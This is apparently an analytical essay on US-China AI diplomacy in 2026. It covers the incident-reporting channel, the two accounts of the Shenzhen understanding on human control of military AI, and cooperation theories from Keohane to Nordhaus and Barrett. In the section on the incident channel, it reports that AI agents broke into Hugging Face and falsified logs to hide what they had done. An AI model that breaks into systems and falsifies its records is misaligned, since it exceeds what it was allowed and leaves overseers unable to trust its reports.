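On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

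Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but warned that the countries' interests would not always coincide. Two days later, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supported dialogue to prevent misuse but criticized Washington for promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports to China.

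### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this.

The Chinese version is more general. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The White House had not published its own account when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu*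 (2026) appeared.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject of the talks** | "Super intelligence", a term both sides agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| **Military use** | Humans take part in all military decisions, and AI does not carry out major actions on its own | AI stays under human control |
| **Wider rules** | Moderate regulation that the two governments work out together | The UN as the main channel for governing AI |

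The two accounts don't contradict each other, but China has publicly accepted much less than Bessent described. If a Chinese drone swarm later chose its own targets, the United States could cite little beyond its Treasury secretary's television interview as evidence that China had agreed to prevent this.

Neither government has explained what counts as a major military action or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. A commander might approve a whole operation once or confirm every strike. Even confirming every strike could mean little if software proposed 300 targets an hour to a single officer, who would have 12 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under the pressure of war could come to depend on a machine's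 recommendations. He added that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The governments have not said publicly which incidents would require a warning, and experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's threshold, officials might exchange warnings about trivial break-ins every week. If they waited for the kind of harm Chan described, they might say nothing about a swarm of AI agents that had entered a power grid but not yet damaged it, when a warning would be most useful.

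Neither government can warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo said both would first need to require major AI companies at home to report serious incidents. Even that may not be enough, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July falsified logs to hide what they had done. A company whose agents did the same could unknowingly file a late or false report.

As of mid-November, nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The country responsible might have to switch off the model or hand over its records, or it might not have to do anything further. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought news of an incident affecting nuclear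 command systems should quickly reach the two leaders.

A hotline also works only if the other side answers. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

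A warning also has to be believable. Suppose an American AI agent damages a Chinese port, and Beijing thinks there is a 40% chance that it was a deliberate attack. Washington would send a warning after 90% of accidents, but would also send a false one after 50% of deliberate attacks. Beijing should then lower its estimate to about 27% if a warning arrives and raise it to about 77% if none does. If Washington sent a warning after every accident and every deliberate attack, Beijing would have no reason to change its estimate when one arrived.

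A warning would be more convincing if it included records from the model, which Chinese engineers could compare with what they saw in their own network. But the records might also reveal how the agent got in or how the model works. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The Center for American Progress suggested a useful trial, in which American officials would brief the Chinese on the Hugging Face attack and take questions.

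### The November session and the Miami summit

The White House said in September that the next session of the dialogue would take place by November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November, although it gave the original deadline as the end of the year. It is unclear whether the session took place, because no widely reported account of it had appeared by 5 December, whereas a public statement followed September's talks within days.

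Xi and Trump have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. In early December Trump said Xi would come, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the United States was cutting back the G20's agenda and that officials saw the summit as a setting for the two men to meet.

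The G20's official themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, as Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) reports. This makes a G20 agreement on AI limits very unlikely. The US and Chinese presidents could still put the Shenzhen understanding in writing or settle who will run the incident channel, since neither step needs the other members' consent. They will also need time to discuss their trade truce, which expires on 10 January, and that will leave less time for AI.

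### What each side says about slowing down

On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." After Shenzhen he told CNBC that the United States had to stay ahead because AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and American laboratories provided the best defence. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as saying the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

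Trump publicly opposed any global rules in Shenzhen, but he was more open to regulation after the meeting. According to Frudd, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. This sounds like a safety standard that wouldn't restrict the AI race. At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, he repeated that whoever wins the AI race wins.

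Chinese experts have made a similar distinction between safety and speed. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that several of them opposed slowing down at a forum in Hong Kong, after Amodei and Sam Altman published new appeals on 30 November. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that development mattered most and that restrictions should target systems able to exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, recommended treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, accepted that AI had begun to improve itself but didn't want to slow it down. These men advise the government but don't speak for it, though their position is close to Beijing's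 official statements.

The Center for American Progress wants the dialogue to cover the pace of AI development anyway. It argues that neither government has to trust the other, because both would suffer if they lost control of AI. China's Communist Party might be particularly worried about an American company rushing out a dangerous model under pressure from investors. The think tank proposes that the governments start a working group on pacing, publish research on keeping AI under control, and define a "genuine security threat" that would oblige them to slow down.

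Its proposal for a shared definition builds on a post by China's state broadcaster, which set two conditions for talks. The conditions were that Washington distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and show that any rules also bind American companies. The Center for American Progress believes the United States mostly meets the second condition, because Washington delayed American models over the summer and an Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028. But the federal system for reviewing models is secret, so Beijing can't check how strictly it treats American companies. Before September's talks, Washington had also suggested that companies in both countries police themselves, which would give Beijing even less to check.

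The September summit produced a channel and further talks, but neither government announced a shared definition or a plan to discuss pace. The proposal is still a low-risk way to find out whether Bessent is right that China won't pause, because discussing which danger would justify slowing down doesn't commit either government to slowing down.

### Why warnings and human control came first

A government that quickly warns its rival about an accident protects itself as well as the rival, because the warning can prevent retaliation. Governments may still want to hide embarrassing incidents, but they give up no AI capability by reporting them. Human control over weapons is also easy to promise, because generals don't want to lose control of their own forces. Neither promise limits how fast a government can develop AI.

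A limit on pace would require each side to give up an advantage it hopes to gain. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

The Cold War followed the same order, with nine years between the hotline and the first limits on long-range missiles, agreed in the SALT talks. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles, and both countries had enough to destroy the other several times over, so a few hundred more would have changed little. Satellites had also made the launchers easy to count. With AI, each government still expects a better model to bring real advantages, and neither can use satellites to tell how good the other's models are. The hotline did not by itself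 lead to the missile limits, so an incident channel won't necessarily lead to limits on AI.

Common tests seem a more plausible next step. Sun Bingyan, a scholar at China's University of International Relations, said in Ifeng's *围绕AI议题，中美后续沟通重点是什么？* (2026) that the two sides still had to agree on which problems are safety risks, which belong under research and development rules, and which incidents to report. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods fits this suggestion. American and Chinese officials could compare tests without revealing their best models, although they would learn less than if they ran the tests together.

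### AI talks inside a trade truce

Holding the AI talks within the trade consultations has advantages. Bessent and He meet regularly and have direct access to their presidents. They can also link issues, for instance by exchanging lower tariffs for a Chinese commitment on testing. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that progress on something relatively easy, such as farm trade, could build trust for harder subjects (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

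The trade talks have so far continued despite considerable friction. Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports that a working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23–24 November, a week after the American rule on renting chips abroad and amid new tariff threats from Trump. But the disputes are accumulating. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said the United States was not trying to strangle China. The same day, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using chip rules to suppress Chinese AI. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that Washington says China has not kept its promise to ease supplies of rare earths.

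If the trade truce collapsed, the AI talks could end too. Suppose the truce has a 30% chance of collapsing in a given year and a separate AI agreement has a 10% chance. If the truce's collapse always ended the AI agreement, the agreement's chance of lasting the year would fall from 90% to 63%. Linking the two might make both governments more careful, but even if that halved both risks, the AI agreement would have an 81% chance of lasting, still below the 90% it would have on its own. Linkage makes sense only if it produces an AI commitment that the two governments would not otherwise make.

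China has cut off safety talks over other disputes before. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military meetings, including those on safety at sea, and suspended talks on climate change. Similarly, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, the treaty meant to follow SALT I. The US–Soviet naval meetings continued because officers ran them as a technical matter and neither government used them to punish the other.

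The incident channel should therefore be separate from the trade talks, with technical staff who keep answering if those talks stop. A limit on the pace of AI development would be harder to separate, because China would probably want chips or tariff cuts in return, which are what the trade officials have to offer.

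## Institutions, small groups and clubs in place of a leader

Even a simple warning channel needs people to staff it, collect reports and judge whether each side is keeping its word. A leading state could do this work for everyone, but neither the United States nor China has offered to. Political scientists and economists have studied several ways for states to share the work. Each works only under certain conditions, and frontier AI meets some of those conditions better than others.

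### What institutions add

Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties the clothes that a laundry hangs outside. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 on indoor dryers. The economist Ronald Coase argued that they don't need a government to solve this. Even if the factory has the right to pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, and both are better off. If states could bargain this easily, they could reach agreements without a leader.

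*After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) explains why states usually can't bargain their way to an efficient outcome as Coase's argument suggests. That argument assumes clear legal rights, full information and no transaction costs, and none of these conditions holds in world politics. Keohane argued that states create international institutions to supply part of what is missing.

Institutions make bargaining easier, because governments that already share a forum, a staff and some basic rules don't have to start again with each new problem. If American and Chinese officials had agreed on a definition of an AI incident, for instance, they could reuse it in a rule on testing. Institutions also let governments trade a concession on one issue for one on another.

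Institutions also supply information. A buyer who can't tell a good used car from a bad one won't pay the price of a good one, so some honest sellers can't find a buyer. A government that makes decisions in secret has a similar problem, since its partners can't tell whether it means to comply. Keohane therefore thought that open governments, despite their leaks, have an advantage in making agreements. In AI, Beijing's closed decision-making and Washington's secret system for reviewing models make each government's promises harder to trust. An institution that gave both governments the same reliable data would help.

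Finally, institutions make reputation more valuable. A government may keep a rule that hurts it this year so that others will sign agreements with it next year. But Keohane noted that this works only when breaches aren't secret and others can still retaliate. If a government would gain 5 by cheating but lose agreements worth 20 if caught, it will cheat unless the chance of getting caught is at least 25%. If cheating might win the AI race outright, the government may not care about future agreements.

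Keohane also argued that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, so he expected many of them to outlast American dominance. The substitute appeal system at the World Trade Organization is a later example that fits his argument. But the United States and China have very few shared institutions to maintain in AI so far. Keohane thought states could create institutions without a leader if they shared strong enough interests, though he didn't claim it would be easy.

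He described a problem that could affect shared safety research. Countries with much to learn and little to contribute are the keenest to join such projects, which fail without the strong countries. A research pool that attracted 40 governments but none of the leading laboratories would have little to share.

### The realist reply

*The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) argues that institutions have very little influence on what states do. Mearsheimer is a realist, the political science term for someone who sees world politics mainly as a competition for power. In his view, states have no authority above them, can all hurt each other, and can never be certain of each other's intentions, so they worry that partners will cheat or gain more than they do. Cheating is especially dangerous in military matters, because new weapons can change the balance of power quickly.

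On this account, powerful states design institutions to keep or increase their power. Mearsheimer accepted that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but he credited the balance between American and Soviet power behind it. He also accepted that rivals can make deals that roughly reflect their relative power and address the fear of cheating, as in Cold War arms control. A pace rule that preserved the American lead might match the current distribution of power, but nobody has yet shown how to rule out cheating.

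Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that Mearsheimer's predictions had been wrong. In 1990 he had written that NATO might disintegrate without the Soviet threat, but five years later it was taking steps to expand. They also asked why governments would invest so much in institutions that made no difference.

Keohane and Martin's best argument starts from the realist claim that states must assume the worst because they can't be sure what others intend. If that is true, reliable information should be especially valuable in military matters. An institution could also reassure states that a deal's benefits are balanced, for example by revealing what each member spends on its army. But Keohane and Martin conceded that institutions won't matter if there are only two states and their interests are completely opposed.

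NATO's survival is good evidence that institutions can outlast their original purpose, but weaker evidence that they can restrain rivals, because its members are allies. An institution's ability to restrain rivals over AI would depend largely on whether its inspectors could learn things that a government's own spies could not. They probably could if their task were to compare test results or count declared chips. But if a dangerous project could fit in a small hidden site, the institution might have little reliable information to offer, and Mearsheimer's pessimism about cheating would be justified.

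### Small groups that pay for everyone

In the earlier example of an AI rule that costs 10 a year and is worth 30 in all, two states that each get 25% of the benefit could pay for it together. Political scientists call the smallest set of states that can do this a k-group.

Each of the two states would pay up to 7.5, its share of the benefit, to get the rule, but would much prefer to pay 2.5 and leave the rest to the other. If both offer only 2.5, they raise 5 and the rule fails. An equal split is the obvious compromise, but either state might refuse it if it thought the other was richer or had caused more of the danger.

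Rivalry leaves less room for compromise. If each state minds the other's advantage as much as it values its own gain (k = 1 in Grieco's formula for relative gains), the acceptable range for each state's payment shrinks from 2.5–7.5 to 4.2–5.8. A state would refuse to pay more than about 5.8 because the other would come out too far ahead.

Adding members changes the bargaining in ways that depend on how many the group needs:

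- **Three states with 15% of the benefit each** gain 13.5 together, but any two of them gain only 9. The group needs all three, so each can hold out for better terms.
- **Four states with 15% each** gain 18 together and need only three to pay, so each may wait for the others.

Agreements about money can also be unstable when there are three or more members. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) gives the example of three regions that share a gain of 300 equally. If a majority can change the terms, two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and the bargaining can continue without end. A fixed formula, such as payment in proportion to national income, leaves members less to bargain over.

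Nordhaus also shows why fewer and larger states provide more of a public good. In his simplest model, states without an agreement make a fraction of the ideal effort equal to the sum of their squared shares of the world economy. Ten equal countries would make 10% of the ideal effort, and two would make 50%. For the real distribution of national incomes, the figure is about 12%. Safety research might follow a similar pattern if countries benefited from it in proportion to their income.

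Frontier AI suits small groups in one respect, because few countries can build the most capable models. The United States and China could uphold a rule on the pace of development if both wanted one. A group of American allies could pay for better tests, but their money could not replace restraint by China.

### Treaties that wait for enough members

Many treaties take effect only after a certain number of states have joined, so that the first to sign don't bear the costs alone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals had joined. A government that fears slowing down alone might agree to limit the pace of AI development on similar terms.

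*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to study how many states will stay in a treaty that no outside authority can enforce. In one, the number of members and the terms of the treaty are determined together. In the other, states interact repeatedly and can't rely on punishments that they would later prefer to negotiate away. In both, treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem.

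A small example with the same structure as Nordhaus's model shows why. Ten identical states each choose how many units of restraint to provide. Each unit is worth 1 to every state, whoever provides it, and a state loses half the square of the number of units it provides. A state acting alone provides one unit. Treaty members also count the benefit to each other, so four members provide four units each. If one leaves, it goes back to one unit and the other three drop to three units each.

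| Members | Units from each member | Payoff for staying | Payoff for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With no treaty, each of the ten gets 9.5, and all would be far better off in a full treaty. But a member of a full treaty gains 31.5 by leaving, since it avoids nearly all its costs and still benefits from the others' restraint. Only treaties with two or three members last.

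A treaty can keep more members by requiring less of them. If all ten states agreed to provide only 1.2 units each, a state that left while the others kept providing that amount would gain only 0.02, so mild embarrassment might be enough to keep it in. But each state would get a payoff of only about 11.3, barely more than with no treaty. Barrett's work is best known for this trade-off, in which self-enforcing treaties tend to have many members only when they achieve little.

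Requiring all ten states to join solves the problem only if, when one state refuses, the others would really rather have no treaty than an incomplete one. Under the requirement, a state that refused would get 9.5 instead of 50. But the other nine could still get 41.5 each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to drop the requirement. If they did, the state that refused would get 81.5.

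That may be more likely for AI than for climate change. In the example, each unit of restraint is equally useful whoever provides it, as with cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide. But if a single breakout could cause a disaster, restraint by nine states would be much less useful without the tenth. A state that left would also destroy much of the safety it hoped to gain from the others' restraint. Barrett's result is therefore probably too pessimistic for governments that all fear such a disaster, though it may fit a government that believes it can race safely while others hold back. Having only two members is also less of a limitation for a treaty when those two do most of the frontier work.

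The condition for taking effect also has to ensure that the right states join. By Epoch AI's figures, a treaty that takes effect once its members hold two-thirds of the world's compute could do so with the United States alone. The threshold would have to exceed 85% to make China's 15% share necessary, so it would be simpler to require both countries by name.

A state whose membership is essential can demand something in return for joining. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only if the industrial countries that ratified it accounted for at least 55% of all industrial countries' emissions. After the United States refused to join in 2001, the treaty could not reach that threshold without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

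Requiring ratification by named states can also block a treaty for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, and it is still not in force. Its members nevertheless built a worldwide network of stations that detects nuclear tests. Governments could similarly build and test inspection methods for AI before a rule on the pace of development took effect.

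### Clubs that penalize outsiders

A club gives states a reason to join that is separate from the public good itself. According to Nordhaus, members of a successful club must share something valuable, each must gain from belonging, they must be able to exclude or penalize outsiders at little cost to themselves, and none must want to leave.

In Nordhaus's proposed climate club, each member would keep its domestic price of carbon dioxide at or above an agreed level. To make other countries join, members would also put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus prefers this tariff to a charge on the carbon in each product because most emissions come from goods that countries never export.

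He tested the idea with a model of 15 regions, such as the United States, China and the EU, in which each region cares only about its own income. The model covered four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At $12.50 or $25, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

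The American case shows how the incentives work. Suppose the price is $25 and all the other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4% tariff, joining would also let it avoid $15.6 billion in losses from other countries' tariffs and gain $36.7 billion from its own, for a net benefit of $44.1 billion.

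These penalties are believable because small tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, at least in the model. But resuming an AI race to punish a state that cheated would also endanger the state imposing the punishment.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus would change trade law to forbid retaliation, but a powerful outsider might ignore the change. At medium tariffs, the $100 target also produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions preferred the penalty to the cost of joining. *Dynamic climate clubs* (Nordhaus, 2021) notes that early models of climate clubs covered only a single period, so they didn't show how a club would cope as conditions changed.

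Something like a club has worked for the ozone layer. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with outsiders, and in 1990 they created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. But replacing spray-can gases was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a possible lead in AI would be.

### What an AI club could withhold

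| Benefit kept for members | Who would miss it | Why China might not |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced chips** | Countries without their own chip industry | It already can't buy the best ones and is building substitutes |
| **Closed models and cloud services** | Governments and companies that rely on them | It has models only months behind |
| **Access to customers** | Developers that want to sell abroad | It has a huge home market, and anyone can download its open models |
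| **Safety research and test results** | Developers everywhere | It might miss them, but its less safe models would also endanger members |

Withholding safety research is a poor penalty. If a club refused to tell a Chinese company how to stop its model from helping with biological weapons, the club's own citizens would be in more danger. Members should therefore share this research widely and use chips or sales as the incentive to join.

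A club has less influence over a country that can replace more of what membership provides. Suppose access to members' chips, models and customers is worth 10 a year. A country that can replace only a tenth of that loses 9 by staying out, so it would accept a rule that cost it up to 9. If China can replace 70%, it loses only 3, and if its chips improve until it can replace 90%, it loses only 1. The club could therefore hold the first country to a strict rule but China only to a mild one.

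A pace rule resembles the $100 carbon price because it would require a leading AI power to give up a great deal. China could also retaliate, for instance by restricting rare earth exports again. The United States could probably retaliate against a club led by China by restricting chip exports or access to its financial system.

A club is therefore a poor way to make either leading power accept a pace rule. It would be much more useful once both had joined, because they could then deny chips to any third country that tried to race ahead. MIRI's draft agreement uses export controls in this way.

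### Shared expert knowledge

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described how networks of specialists can help governments agree. He called such a network an epistemic community, meaning experts who share an understanding of a problem, standards for judging evidence, and goals for policy. When officials are uncertain, for example about what causes a danger they want to avoid, they may turn to these experts, who can then shape what their governments believe is in the national interest.

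Haas had studied efforts to clean up the Mediterranean, which required Arab states to work with Israel, and Greece with Turkey, despite their conflicts. He found that governments took stronger action against pollution where marine scientists and environmental officials had gained influence. In the same 1992 collection, Emanuel Adler argued that American strategists had developed the main ideas of nuclear arms control and helped spread them to Soviet experts.

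AI researchers have similar contacts. In March 2024 Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Contacts like these could produce common definitions and tests that a government would reject if its rival had written them alone.

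Experts are less likely to produce a rule on the pace of AI development soon, because they do not agree on how large the danger is or whether slowing down would reduce it. Several of the Chinese experts who spoke in Hong Kong after Amodei's latest appeal wanted safety rules but opposed a slowdown. Experts also need freedom to speak and access to officials. Soviet biologists knew a great deal about the dangers of germ weapons, but many worked on the secret programme to make these weapons.

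### Rules that spread through a large market

A government with a big market can sometimes spread its rules without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012, after the EU's success in getting foreign companies to follow its standards. The effect requires a market too valuable to leave, officials able to enforce the rules, and a willingness to set stricter rules than other governments. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as European consumers, and making a separate version for Europe must cost more than following the European rule everywhere.

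The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, including those that foreign companies offer in Europe. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest fine is 3% of a company's worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

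OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply with the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. Companies that did not sign must still obey the law, but they can choose other ways to show that they comply.

Several of these companies already had safety policies, so their signatures don't prove that the EU changed their behaviour, though signing may make those policies harder to abandon. Developers usually train one model for the whole world, so they are likely to run the same expensive safety tests for Europe as for everyone else. But they can still offer the final product on different terms in different regions. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, did not let people or companies based in the EU use the model directly.

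The European law seems to have had less effect on other governments than on companies. South Korea has passed a broad AI law of its own, but Fang and Zhang found that few countries had adopted the European model.

Market rules also have trouble reaching models that companies are still using only for their own research. The EU could require a laboratory to test a model before release, but it has much less power to limit how the laboratory uses it at home before then. The Brussels effect is therefore much better suited to safety standards than to rules on pace.

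### Which mechanism suits which rule

| | For a safety standard | For a pace rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Institution** | Collects incident reports and compares tests | Useful if its inspectors can find hidden work |
| **Small group** | A few rich states can pay for shared tests | Only the United States and China together would be enough |
| **Entry condition** | Seldom necessary | Reassures each side that it won't slow down alone |
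| **Club** | Can attract countries that need chips or customers | Can restrain third countries once both powers have joined |
| **Shared expertise** | Defines dangers and designs tests | Can change beliefs about the danger but can't stop cheating |
| **Large market** | Reaches products sold there | Barely reaches research inside companies |

A few countries could introduce many safety standards without waiting for both leading powers. If Britain, Japan and the EU used the same test for AI in hospitals, their patients would benefit even if China used a different one. Developers would have a reason to pass the test, and other countries could adopt it later.

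Standards against the worst kinds of misuse, by contrast, need to include both the United States and China, even though they do not limit the speed of development. If every American company trained its models to refuse help with biological weapons but a Chinese company published an equally capable open model that did not refuse, people anywhere could download it. The same would be true if the careless company were American.

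A pace rule needs both the United States and China from the start, and no single mechanism in the table could sustain it. An entry condition could assure each government that it would not be slowing down alone, but it couldn't stop either from cheating afterwards. Inspectors might detect cheating, but only if both governments gave them access. The club could then deal with countries that tried to profit from the pause, because the United States and China would together control most of the chips those countries would need.

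## Middle powers, international bodies and crises as sources of agreement

Since 2023, other governments have tried to agree on AI rules without waiting for the United States or China to lead. Many are middle powers, which have significant economic or technical strength but don't build the most capable models. They have brought the two rivals together several times, but seldom for a commitment that would require either to give anything up.

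### Four summits with changing aims

Senior American and Chinese representatives appeared on stage together at Bletchley Park in November 2023 (RNA News, *The great powers signed up to Sunak’s AI summit*), where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI's risks and opportunities. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to set limits on acceptable risk and to stop developing any model they couldn't keep within those limits. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its statement. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes a wider turn that year towards innovation, sovereignty and competition. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. India's summit in February 2026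 concentrated on access and economic development, and both the United States and China endorsed its voluntary declaration. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Bletchley, may be the most useful product of the summits because it gives negotiators a common account of the evidence.

### What the permanent bodies can do

None of the bodies in this table can inspect a laboratory or limit a training run.

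| | Members | Powers | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network of national AI institutes** | Ten founders, including the US, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China | Compares methods and runs joint tests | Joint tests since 2024 |
| **UN scientific panel** | 40 experts from around the world | Reports on the evidence each year, leaving out military AI | The General Assembly appointed it in February 2026, over American opposition |
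| **UN Global Dialogue** | All UN members | Discussion only | Yearly meetings, with the first planned for July 2026 |
| **Council of Europe convention** | Signatories include the US, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China | Binds states that ratify it | Duties to protect human rights and democracy |
| **G20 ministers' principles** | All G20 members, including the US, China and Russia | None | Ministers endorsed them in September 2026 |

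The national institutes come closest to giving governments something they can't easily get elsewhere. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other countries then wanted to learn from AISI, and that Britain planned to publish guidance on testing at the institutes' July meeting. In an early joint exercise, the institutes found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result, which is why common methods matter.

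But an institute can test only the models it can access. According to the Armenian site Mitk, the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to share new models with Britain until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to American systems. The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* (2026) also mentions reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. If Washington decides what the institutes can test, China has reason to doubt that their results are independent.

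The UN bodies include China and most of the countries that other groups leave out. However, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues point out in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that the UN can't override its members, lacks technical staff and faces spending cuts. Because it usually seeks consensus, it also tends to produce the weakest text that everyone can accept. This is less of a problem for a scientific panel, which can be useful without anyone voting on policy. But a government that opposed the panel's creation can easily ignore its findings.

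The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, but it excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. It also mostly leaves out research on unreleased systems. A government could therefore comply fully while its companies raced to build a more capable model.

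### The principles G20 ministers accepted

On 2 September 2026, every G20 member accepted an American text on technology policy. The text is non-binding and calls on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, according to Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* and InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026).

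The text of *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) is milder. It never mentions AI by name and contains no clause against new bodies. Under the principles, governments should apply each sector's existing rules where appropriate, limit new regulation to problems that existing law can't handle, and consider what people lose when useful technology arrives late. International cooperation remains voluntary. Washington had asked the G20 to avoid new bodies the day before, so either it gave up the clause or reporters were describing its aims rather than the text.

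This wording allows for a safety standard. A model that escapes its developer's control is arguably a problem that existing law can't handle, and the principles favour international standards that specify results and leave the method open. The G20 ministers (2026) also encouraged better ways of measuring AI in their joint statement, but they added that consumers would decide through free competition which models best meet their needs. Consumers, however, have little reason to pay for safeguards that mostly protect other people.

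China and Russia could both accept the principles because the text requires no government to give anything up. Barrett found the same pattern in treaties with many members. Nine days later, a commentary on the Chinese state portal China.com.cn accused the United States of hiding selfish calculations in the principles.

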